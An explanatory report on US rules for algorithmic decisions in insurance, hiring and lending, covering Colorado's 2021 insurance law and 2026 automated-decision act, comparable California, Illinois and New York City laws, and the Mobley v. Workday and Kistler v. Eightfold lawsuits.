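Colorado has had the most ambitious insurance law on the subject since 2021. Section 10-3-1104.9 of its statutes prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data (such as credit scores, shopping habits or court records), or algorithms that rely on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, or gender identity or expression. The law covers marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims, and health insurers' reviews of whether care is necessary. Most commercial insurance is exempt.

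Under Colorado's statute, an insurer's use of outside data is unfair if the data correlate with a protected trait, the result is disproportionately negative for people with that trait, and the harm exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and costs. Because the insurer's intent does not matter, the test is a form of disparate impact, a doctrine the federal government turned against four years after Colorado wrote it into its insurance law.

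The commissioner has to write the rules separately for each type of insurance. The first regulation, on governance, applied to life insurers from November 2023, and the state extended it to private auto and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of the outside data and models they use, put the board in charge of oversight, document their tests for unfair discrimination and the results, and vet their vendors. They must also file regular compliance reports with the Colorado Division of Insurance. A company that uses no outside data files a statement saying so.

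Colorado's governance regulation lets insurers choose which test to use. In September 2023, the state's insurance division published a draft rule that would have prescribed a test for life insurance, but the NAIC's May 2026 list shows only the governance regulation for Colorado. The draft is still the clearest example of what a regulator's test might measure.

Life insurers usually do not record race, so under the draft they would estimate it from names and addresses. Suppose half the people with an applicant's name are Black and half are white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then three to one, a probability of 75%. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals but can support comparisons between large groups.

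The insurer would then compare approval rates, holding constant age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If it found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points, it would have to find out which outside data contributed. A similar threshold of 5% would apply to premiums per $1,000 of coverage. If an insurer approved 88% of white applicants and 81% of Black applicants, the 7-point gap would trigger the second stage. The same approval rates would pass the four-fifths rule used in hiring, because 81 divided by 88 is 0.92. The 5-point threshold is much stricter than the four-fifths rule when a company approves most applicants.

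Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions largely leaves insurers to this regime. An insurer subject to the 2021 law counts as compliant with the new one "in the practice of insurance", though not in its own hiring. The 2021 law addresses bias, while the new one gives people notice, a way to correct wrong data and a chance of human review. From January 2027, a Coloradan denied a car loan by software can ask for correction and review under the new law, but one denied car insurance cannot. The legislature authorized the insurance commissioner to write rules on consumer notices, which could close part of the gap. Home insurers may face the fewest requirements, because they appear to qualify as compliant under the 2021 law, yet the governance regulation does not cover home insurance.

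### Actuarial fairness and equal outcomes

In insurance law, "unfair discrimination" has traditionally meant charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. This reflects a principle insurers call actuarial fairness, under which each customer pays in proportion to the losses and expenses the company expects from them, regardless of group. An equal-outcomes standard instead compares what different groups pay.

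Suppose an auto insurer charges group A $1,000 on average and group B $1,200, while their average claims are $800 and $900. Group B's premiums are 20% higher, but its claims are only 12.5% higher. Group A pays $1.25 per dollar of expected claims, and at that rate group B's average premium would be $1,125. The whole $200 difference is unfair under an equal-outcomes standard, but only $75 of it is unfair under actuarial fairness. Colorado's statute is nearer to the actuarial view because it allows for losses and costs. The 2023 draft test began with equal outcomes, since it flagged price gaps without first comparing claims.

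The standard argument for actuarial fairness is that an insurer that ignores a real difference in risk will lose its lowest-cost customers. If equal numbers of drivers cost $500 and $1,000 a year, an insurer that charges everyone $750 will lose the safer drivers to a rival that can identify them and offers $600. Its remaining customers will then cost more than they pay. This is a good reason for one company not to drop a predictive factor alone, but a weaker argument against a statewide ban, because no rival could use the factor either. Under a ban, though, safer drivers would still pay part of other people's costs.

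The evidence on credit scores, the most disputed factor, partly supports insurers. In a 2007 study of auto insurance, the Federal Trade Commission found that credit-based scores predicted claims. Adding the scores to a risk model raised the predicted risk of Black drivers by about 10% on average, and only about a tenth of that increase came from the scores acting as a proxy for race. The finding is evidence against the idea that credit scores are mainly a proxy for race, but it doesn't address the objection that it is wrong to charge more for a poor credit history that may itself result from past discrimination.

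Actuarial fairness also rules out some uses of software that insurers may want, such as price optimization, in which a company charges more to customers who seem unlikely to shop around. Whether customers shop around has nothing to do with their expected claims. The NAIC's questionnaire lists price optimization among the uses of AI in pricing.

Software that predicts costs accurately can also misjudge patients' medical needs. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software from Optum, a subsidiary of the health insurance company UnitedHealth Group, that predicted medical spending to help select patients for extra care. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software ranked Black patients as less in need. New York's insurance and health regulators quickly told UnitedHealth to show that the software was not discriminatory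 or stop using it, but they acted only after academic researchers had found the problem.

### How much supervision takes place

Nobody outside the state departments can tell how often examiners look at insurers' models. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) lists the kinds of review in which states used the questionnaire, including market conduct and financial examinations, but gives no count of insurers and no findings. In spring 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reported no apparent sign of significant enforcement in states that had adopted the bulletin. No published order appears to penalize an insurer under Colorado's 2021 law either.

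State examination laws keep companies' answers to the questionnaire confidential. Confidentiality probably makes insurers more forthcoming, and an examiner can persuade a company to fix a model without a public dispute. But a shortage of public cases could then reflect either quiet corrections or neglect. Customers whom the old model overcharged may never find out, and in many states they could not sue under the insurance code even if they did.

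Insurers have objected mainly to the breadth of the new scrutiny. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) described the resistance from trade groups. At a meeting recorded by NAIC (2025), the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said the industry saw no need for a model law and preferred further guidance. After hearing from companies, the working group reduced the burden. Under the August draft, an insurer can offer an inventory of models it already has and refer to answers it gave another state, which should save money for a company licensed in forty states. Examiners can also limit their questions to one part of the business.

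Supervision is least developed in claims handling. The model bulletin, the questionnaire and Colorado's statute all cover claims, but New York's guidance and Colorado's draft test do not. A fair test is also harder to design for claims. Two groups of patients may request different treatments for different illnesses, which makes a gap in denial rates difficult to interpret. Some policyholders who believe software denied their claims have sued.

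## The case for state laws on automated decisions

Some rights under the older laws depend on people suspecting a problem. A policyholder whose claim software denied can sue over the software's role only after learning or guessing that it was involved. A job applicant who blames a rejection on bad luck will not file a charge with the EEOC, and a lender that gives reasons for refusing a loan does not have to say that a model produced them.

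The iTutorGroup case shows how much enforcement can depend on one applicant's suspicion. The other rejected applicants had the same rights under the age discrimination statute, but a person who gets a routine rejection has no reason to use them.

Supporters of state laws on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) base their case on this gap. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and two allied groups told Colorado officials that the risks often arise inside a corporate "black box" (EPIC, 2026). A law that makes firms disclose their use of software helps people use the older rights.

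Such laws can also help people harmed by software that did not discriminate against them, such as the welder whose résumé was misread. People can use a right to see and correct their data without proving bias or motive.

### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

Colorado's SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, is the fullest attempt to write these rights into law. It applies to decisions about jobs, homes, loans and other financial services, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers firms of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

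The law applies only if the software "materially influences" the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing a manager's choices. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 600 ranked applications, the other 550 are rejected because of their rank, so the law applies. A recruiter who reads all 600 and chooses before opening the ranking has a good argument that it did not influence the decision.

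The law excludes tools used solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review, provided that they produce no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that influences the result. This exclusion is wider than it looks. Suppose a language model condenses each résumé to five lines and omits a welder's main certification. The recruiter rejects the welder after reading the accurate-looking summary. The software has changed the outcome, but the employer can argue that the exclusion applies because the software only summarized.

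The law also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid such decisions. This exclusion probably protects a chatbot's maker more than its users, because a manager who pastes in résumés and asks for a ranking intends to use the chatbot for a consequential decision.

Colorado's newer act gives several industries their own terms, which Holland & Knight (2026) describe as absent or underdeveloped in the earlier act. Hospitals, health plans and their contractors are mostly exempt, except as employers. A Colorado hospital that ranks nurses with software must therefore give them the full set of rights, but its patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, plus further information if software decides who gets financial assistance. Medical devices under federal oversight are exempt, as is software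 for preventing fraud or detecting money laundering. Schools can rely on their existing procedures for student records, and lenders can add the Colorado information to the notice that federal law already requires. The state's separate insurance law covers most insurers instead.

### How a rejected applicant would use the law

Suppose the welder applies to a Colorado employer in March 2027, and the software misreads twelve years of experience as two. Before using the software, the employer must give notice that the software will play a part in the decision. A prominent link or posting near the application form is enough, but an applicant who sees the same notice on forty job pages will learn little from it.

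The notice after a rejection is more useful. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights. Adverse outcomes include refusals, as well as prices or terms bad enough to materially limit a person's access. If the welder asks, the employer must also name the software, its version and its developer, and give the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The employer can withhold trade secrets but must say when it does.

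An employer often cannot answer such questions alone, so the law also requires developers that sell software for these decisions to give their customers a statement of intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as they know them, the software's known limits, instructions for human review, and whatever customers reasonably need to write their notices. If a developer withholds any of this information, the employer's duty to pass it on is reduced accordingly.

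The welder can then ask how to see and correct the data. The right to correct covers inaccurate facts, such as the two years of experience, but excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The rank of 400th therefore stands until someone reconsiders the application.

The last right is reconsideration. The law requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, such as the résumé itself, and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the software's limits and the main factors behind its result.

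But the employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. If an employer rejects 590 of 600 applicants and 5% of them ask for a 15-minute review, the reviews take about seven and a half hours. If all of them ask, the reviews take almost 150 hours, and many employers would call that unreasonable. A lender reviewing one refused mortgage has a much weaker excuse. The act also does not require an employer to hold the job open, so the welder may win the review after someone else has started work.

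Deployers must keep records for at least three years after each decision, and developers for three years after creating a record. The records must be enough to show compliance with the law and may include version numbers and change logs, which could help a rejected applicant who later sues for discrimination. The law does not expressly require firms to keep every applicant's score.

### What the draft rules add

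The legislature told the attorney general to write detailed rules by January 1, 2027, the day the rest of the law takes effect. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* called for a first draft on August 11, 2026, a revision by September 23 and a hearing on October 26. The revision appeared on October 6, which left businesses and advocacy groups less than three weeks to study it before the hearing.

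Colorado's statute requires a firm to describe the software's role in a decision but does not explicitly require it to say why it decided against the person. The most important addition in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required the firm to give the principal reasons, with specificity. Simply citing internal standards would not have been enough. A firm that relied on an inference, such as an applicant's likely income, would have had to identify the inference and the data behind it, and a firm that relied on a score would have had to reveal the score. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant who must pay a double deposit learns that software rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score.

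This would give job and rental applicants something close to the explanation that refused borrowers have had since the 1970s. Under a principle the draft borrowed from the CFPB's 2022 circular, a firm that could not explain how its software influenced a decision would break the rule. The required detail was uneven, though. The draft accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason, which would leave a rejected person guessing which condition mattered.

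The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, objected that several provisions of the August draft went beyond what the legislature had authorized (AFSA, 2026). The duty to state reasons is open to that objection, because the statute lets the attorney general clarify how firms describe the software's role and the data it used but does not mention reasons for the outcome. The department can answer that a firm cannot describe the software's role "in a manner that is reasonably understandable" without saying what in the software's analysis counted against the person. A court could accept either reading.

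The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objected to the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked the department to let firms disclose categories of data sources, such as "public records", instead of naming each broker, court or school. The Chamber argues that the statute would not need to mention categories if firms had to name every source. That does not follow, because a broker's name alone does not reveal whether it supplied a credit file or an eviction record. An applicant whom software has confused with someone else needs the source's name to get the error corrected there. The Chamber has a stronger argument against the draft's presumption that a firm knows where its vendors' suppliers got their data.

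The Chamber also wants to stop people from requesting their final scores and ranks, arguing that these could help fraudsters or competitors reconstruct a model. One person's score reveals little about a model, though thousands of scores paired with their inputs would reveal more. The Chamber also told the department that the statute's human review requirement calls only for a trained person with authority to override the decision. The statute requires more, including that the reviewer consider the primary evidence and not default to the software.

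### The presumption of influence

The hardest dispute is over how to show that software influenced a decision when a person made the final choice. Both standards the department offered in August contained a presumption of influence that a firm could rebut. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, judged that the second standard would make it easier for firms to escape the law, and the department chose that one in October.

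Under Rule 6.1 of the October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, the department would presume material influence if the software's output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". A firm could rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied a hard cutoff or that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, or by presenting other evidence from the time of the decision.

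The Chamber objects that agreement does not prove influence. Suppose a leasing manager reads 50 weak applications, decides on each, and only then looks at the software's advice. The manager refuses 45 applicants whom the software also recommended refusing. Rule 6.1 would presume influence in all 45 refusals even though the software changed none of them. Better software would agree with a careful manager more often, so the presumption would cover more of that manager's decisions. The Chamber adds that firms would have less reason to pay for human review if that review did not exempt them from the law.

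The Chamber is right about the logic, but a rejected tenant cannot prove the software's influence either. A second manager who always copies the software's recommendation will match it in 50 refusals out of 50, and to an outsider the two managers look much alike. Only the landlord has evidence that could distinguish them, such as notes the first manager made before seeing the recommendation, so it is reasonable to put the burden on the landlord. The consequences of a wrong presumption are also modest, because it triggers notices and a chance of review, not a finding of discrimination. The legislature expressly allowed the attorney general to use presumptions in defining the term.

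Other business groups would narrow the law further. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wants the department to recognize that sorting cases for human review is not material influence. This is sensible if the software approves the easy cases and sends the rest to a person, but not if it rejects everyone it doesn't send. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, points out that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's, which is met only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment.

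The Chamber would replace the agreement test with factors such as whether the reviewer understood the subject, looked at relevant information independently, and could reject the output. The last factor is weak evidence, since a reviewer can have the power to reject a recommendation but never use it. The Chamber also asks the department to exclude fixed, human-written cutoffs, including the kind of age cutoff alleged in the iTutorGroup case.

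Consumer groups see the October draft as too easy on firms. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step, but at the October hearing EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, warned that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal for hard cutoffs gives some support to this view. The August draft used a credit score of 580 as an example of an automatic reason for refusal that a firm would have to disclose. Under the October rebuttal, a landlord might argue that the law requires no disclosure because the cutoff determined the decision and the software only applied it. The Chamber also noticed the conflict and asked the department to resolve it by removing the examples.

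The other complaint at the October hearing was about timing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups raised it, and the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after final publication. The department said only that the attorney general would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." That statement is not binding, and Attorney General Phil Weiser's second and last term ends in January 2027. Written comments closed with the hearing, so a firm may have only weeks, or days, between the final text and the compliance date.

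### One enforcer with a small budget

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice, explanation, correction and review duties. The law creates no private right of action, so the welder cannot sue an employer for ignoring a request for review. The welder can complain to the attorney general and can still bring any claim available under other laws.

A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, and Colorado courts can impose a penalty of up to $20,000 for each one. In one example from the August draft, an employer interviewed 10 of 87 applicants and so owed notices to the other 77. If it sent none, it would face a theoretical maximum penalty of $1.54 million.

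Few firms will face anything like that. Until 2030, if a cure is possible, the attorney general must first send a notice of violation and give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. Sending the 77 notices late would probably count as a cure, though by then the employer would have filled the job. The cure period suits small firms that misunderstood a new law, but it also lets a firm wait for a notice of violation before it complies, as long as nobody can show that it knew it was breaking the law.

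The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. That is about 16 hours a week to oversee every covered employer, landlord and lender in the state. The law will be in force for only half of that fiscal year, and the department can draw on its other consumer protection staff. But this budget is too small for systematic inspections, so enforcement will depend largely on complaints from people who have read their notices.

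Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has filed and how many firms it has offered a chance to cure violations. This requirement and the cure period both expire on January 1, 2030, so the law requires two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

### What Colorado dropped from its 2024 act

Colorado passed a more demanding law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. According to Davis Polk, the 2026 law omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact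 assessments, among other elements.

When Polis signed the 2024 act, he objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, which he presented as a departure from ordinary discrimination law. That description is debatable, because Title VII has covered unintended results since *Griggs*. Legislators delayed the act to June 2026. The AI company xAI then sued to block it, and Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* explains that the replacement drew on a working group Polis had convened. The lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

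Businesses had reasonable complaints about the 2024 act. A duty of reasonable care leaves a firm unsure how much testing is enough until a court rules, and a small employer that buys one hiring tool cannot assess it as thoroughly as its developer can. The 2026 duties are easier to follow and also easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a firm sent a notice on time.

Colorado's 2026 law is much stronger against individual errors than against patterns of bias, because nobody in the state now has a general duty to look for bias. Suppose an employer's software advances 8% of older applicants and 12% of younger ones. Every rejected applicant can get a notice, correct a birth date or a job title, and ask for a review, but none of them can see the gap, because it appears only in the combined results. An annual assessment under the 2024 act should have found it. The 2026 law does not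 require the employer to calculate the two rates or keep records designed to show them.

### How other state and city laws compare

Two California regulations, an Illinois statute and a New York City ordinance govern automated decisions. One of the California regulations, the state's privacy rules, takes effect for these decisions on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. The other California regulation, the Illinois statute and the New York City ordinance already apply, but only to employment.

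| Law | Who it covers | What the firm owes | Who enforces it | Can the person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Firms of any size, in seven fields | Notice, explanation within 30 days, correction, human review if commercially reasonable | Attorney general | No new right |
| California privacy rules on ADMT | Businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million, or large-scale handlers or sellers of personal data | Notice before use, access to an explanation, an opt-out or human appeal with exceptions, a risk assessment | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general | No |
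| California employment discrimination rules (2025) | Employers with five or more employees | No discrimination through software, including disparate impact; four years of records | Civil Rights Department | Yes, after getting a right-to-sue notice |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | Employers with one or more employees | Notice that the employer uses AI; no discriminatory effect; no zip codes as a proxy for protected traits | Department of Human Rights | Yes, after filing a charge |
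| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies filling jobs in the city | Independent bias audit within the past year, a public summary, and notice 10 business days before use | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | No new right |

How much a decision must depend on software before a law applies matters as much as what the law requires. California's privacy rules on automated decisions cover software only if a business uses its output without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. New York City's rules apply if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Illinois requires employers to give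 notice whenever they use AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline or several other employment decisions, however much they rely on it.

If the recruiter with 600 ranked applications, discussed earlier, reads only the top 50, no person has analyzed the other 550, so California's privacy rules should apply if the employer is large enough. But the employer does not have to offer an opt-out if the software only assesses candidates' ability to do the job, works for that purpose, and does not unlawfully discriminate. If the recruiter reads all 600 and treats the score as one factor among several, probably neither California's privacy rules nor New York City's law applies. Colorado's law would still apply if the score affected the result, and Illinois would still require notice.

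California's privacy rules and New York City's law require firms to examine their software, but Colorado's law no longer does. A California risk assessment weighs the benefits of a particular use of personal data against its risks to people's privacy. A New York City audit is narrower. An independent auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity and compares them as the four-fifths rule does. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and employers' compliance has been patchy.

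California's employment rules do not require a firm to test its software for bias or to notify applicants, but they make testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when someone sues. This gives employers a reason to test, but applicants still need to learn about the software before they can sue over it.

California legislators have tried to add notice and human review for workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one such bill, SB 7, in October 2025, and its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced another, SB 947, in 2026. If SB 947 has become law, California employers have more duties than the table lists.

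Connecticut's 2026 act began to apply on October 1. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the act requires employers filing federally required advance notices of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved in the layoffs. The disclosure concerns the reason for a layoff, so a worker who reads it would still not know whether software chose who was laid off.

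## The case for private lawsuits

A worker who sues over a layoff can make the employer answer that question under oath. In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents, send written questions and take testimony from employees, a process called discovery. No state notice law gives a rejected applicant comparable powers.

People also keep their right to sue when the administration changes, because the claims belong to them rather than to an agency. In 2024 the EEOC backed Derek Mobley, a job applicant suing the software company Workday, and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted that guidance. Mobley's case continued, and in May 2025, less than a month after President Trump's order against disparate impact, a federal judge in San Francisco allowed him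 to invite other applicants to join a disparate-impact claim.

A suit against a vendor can also affect many employers. An employer with 100 applicants in each group has too few for reliable statistics, but a vendor's software may have scored people for thousands of employers. If the applicants win, the vendor may have to change the product for every employer that uses it.

### Workday as the employer's agent

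Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. His résumé shows that he graduated from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, in 1995. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard with much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

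Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that the employment statutes covered Workday, but she let Mobley try again. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) addressed the second version that July. Title VII, the age discrimination statute and the Americans with Disabilities Act define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that a company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions, and Mobley alleged that Workday's software did both. Lin saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes software from a person who reads résumés.

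Workday argued that the word "agent" serves only to make employers responsible for what their agents do. Lin responded with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who buy the tool do not know this, so they do not intend to discriminate. Unless the vendor counts as an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Her theory does not cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of a company whose email service delivers the rejections.

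Lin rejected Mobley's other main theory, that Workday was an "employment agency". Under the statutes, that term covers only businesses that regularly procure workers for employers or, under two of the statutes, jobs for workers. Mobley had found the jobs himself, and screening people who have already applied is not procuring them. Fetch, a feature now in dispute, brings past applicants to recruiters' attention, which is closer to finding candidates, but Lin dismissed the employment-agency theory for good in 2024.

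She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley can ask to restore those claims if discovery produces evidence of intent. For now his case depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that federal agencies have abandoned.

The agency ruling is a persuasive reading of the statutes and addresses the concern that Title VII may not reach vendors. But one trial judge made it, at a stage when judges must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Workday calls the claims false and denies that its tools make hiring decisions, and no court has found that its software discriminates.

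### How 15,000 people joined the age claim

Under the age discrimination statute, workers can sue together in a collective action, which includes only people who choose to join. A class action automatically covers everyone who fits its definition, though in suits for money members can usually opt out.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) counts people as denied if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature rates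 applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin left the two sides to work out whether "good" counts as a recommendation.

Workday objected that employers use different settings, that some applicants were not qualified, and that the group could be enormous, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform. Lin replied that whether the system harms older applicants has the same answer for all of them, and that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. In July 2025 she added to the group applicants scored by HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

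The notice plan shows how hard it is to find people harmed by software they never saw. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), applicants had to list from memory the employers they had applied to through Workday. An outside administrator would compare each list with a confidential list of employers that had turned on the AI features, and tell people whether they could join. Those who joined had to let the administrator disclose their names to the employers, which might deter people still looking for work. The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice and spread it on social media, not on Workday's platform.

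Lin approved a final plan in December 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced a March 7, 2026 deadline to join (Wiggins Childs, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, 2026), and more than 15,000 people did. If even 10 million people were eligible, about 0.15% of them joined.

### What discovery has and has not reached

The argument that lawsuits force disclosure suffered its worst setback on May 29, 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data the plaintiffs had requested from Workday. Her reason was that Workday's lawyers had curated the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

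One reasonable argument for the privilege is that companies might stop testing if they had to give the results to opposing lawyers. But the ruling gives vendors a reason to run every test through their legal departments. Workday tells the public that it tests its products rigorously, but outsiders cannot check the results. If Workday relied on those tests at trial, it would probably lose the privilege over them.

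Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A party has to hand over only what it possesses or controls, and CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that Workday's contracts give each customer ownership of its own content. In 2025 Lin had thought Workday could probably get the data, because the same contracts allow access under a court order. The applicants must now seek the records from the employers, each of which can raise its own objections. A suit against a vendor may therefore not get plaintiffs the pooled records that make the vendor an attractive defendant.

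Private enforcement also depends on the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in January 2026 Judge Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' attorneys could handle a class action of this size and said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

### California law and the state of the case

Workday's best chance of ending the age claim is its legal argument that the age discrimination statute does not allow disparate-impact claims by job applicants. Workday made the argument in January 2026 and, HR Dive reports, cited the two appeals courts that have agreed. Lin rejected it in March. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on."

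In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal that point early. She held that an immediate appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). So the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, might not rule on the point until after a trial, and it could then reject the theory on which all 15,000 people joined.

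On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed even for people who live and applied for work outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that each employer broke the law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The California act also expressly allows disparate-impact claims over age, so some of the age case could survive even if the plaintiffs lose on the federal question.

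The same order allowed one applicant's disability claim to proceed. She alleges that the software treats medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of illness. HR Dive reports that she has asthma and a history of cancer. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

The plaintiffs also asked for class status in September, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed them and asked Lin to break up the age collective. In filings summarized in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Workday argues that for most of those who joined the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that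 the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the discovery data does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it seems because people join such suits after employers turn them down, so their accounts will contain rejections whether or not the software had any effect. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, older and younger, at both sets of employers. But the plaintiffs must prove their case, and they may not be able to without that data. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

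### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

The two job seekers who filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in a California state court in January 2026 do not need to prove bias. Eightfold sells software that rates how well an applicant matches a job on a scale from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs allege that the company gathers information about applicants beyond what they submit and sells employers an evaluation of each person. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency and its score a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and they make a parallel claim under California law. Eightfold denies the allegations and has said that it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

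The Act's wording gives the plaintiffs a serious argument. A business that evaluates information on people for a fee can be a consumer reporting agency, even if it doesn't assemble that information. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that bears on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or creditworthiness, among other things, and is used or expected to be used for purposes that include employment. The CFPB took a similar view in its 2024 guidance on algorithmic hiring scores, but withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

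If courts accept the theory, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before getting the score and would have to show it to the applicant before rejecting them, as it must with a background report. The welder whose twelve years of experience were recorded as two could correct the mistake while the job was still open. Colorado's law offers an explanation and a correction only after the rejection.

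An applicant's right to see the score would come mainly from the employer's duty. The Act lets a consumer reporting agency leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file it shows a person on request, so an applicant who went straight to the vendor might get the data behind the score but not the score itself. Disputes would also work better for facts than for judgments, because an agency can verify a date of employment but has no obvious way to verify a rating of 2.5 out of 5.

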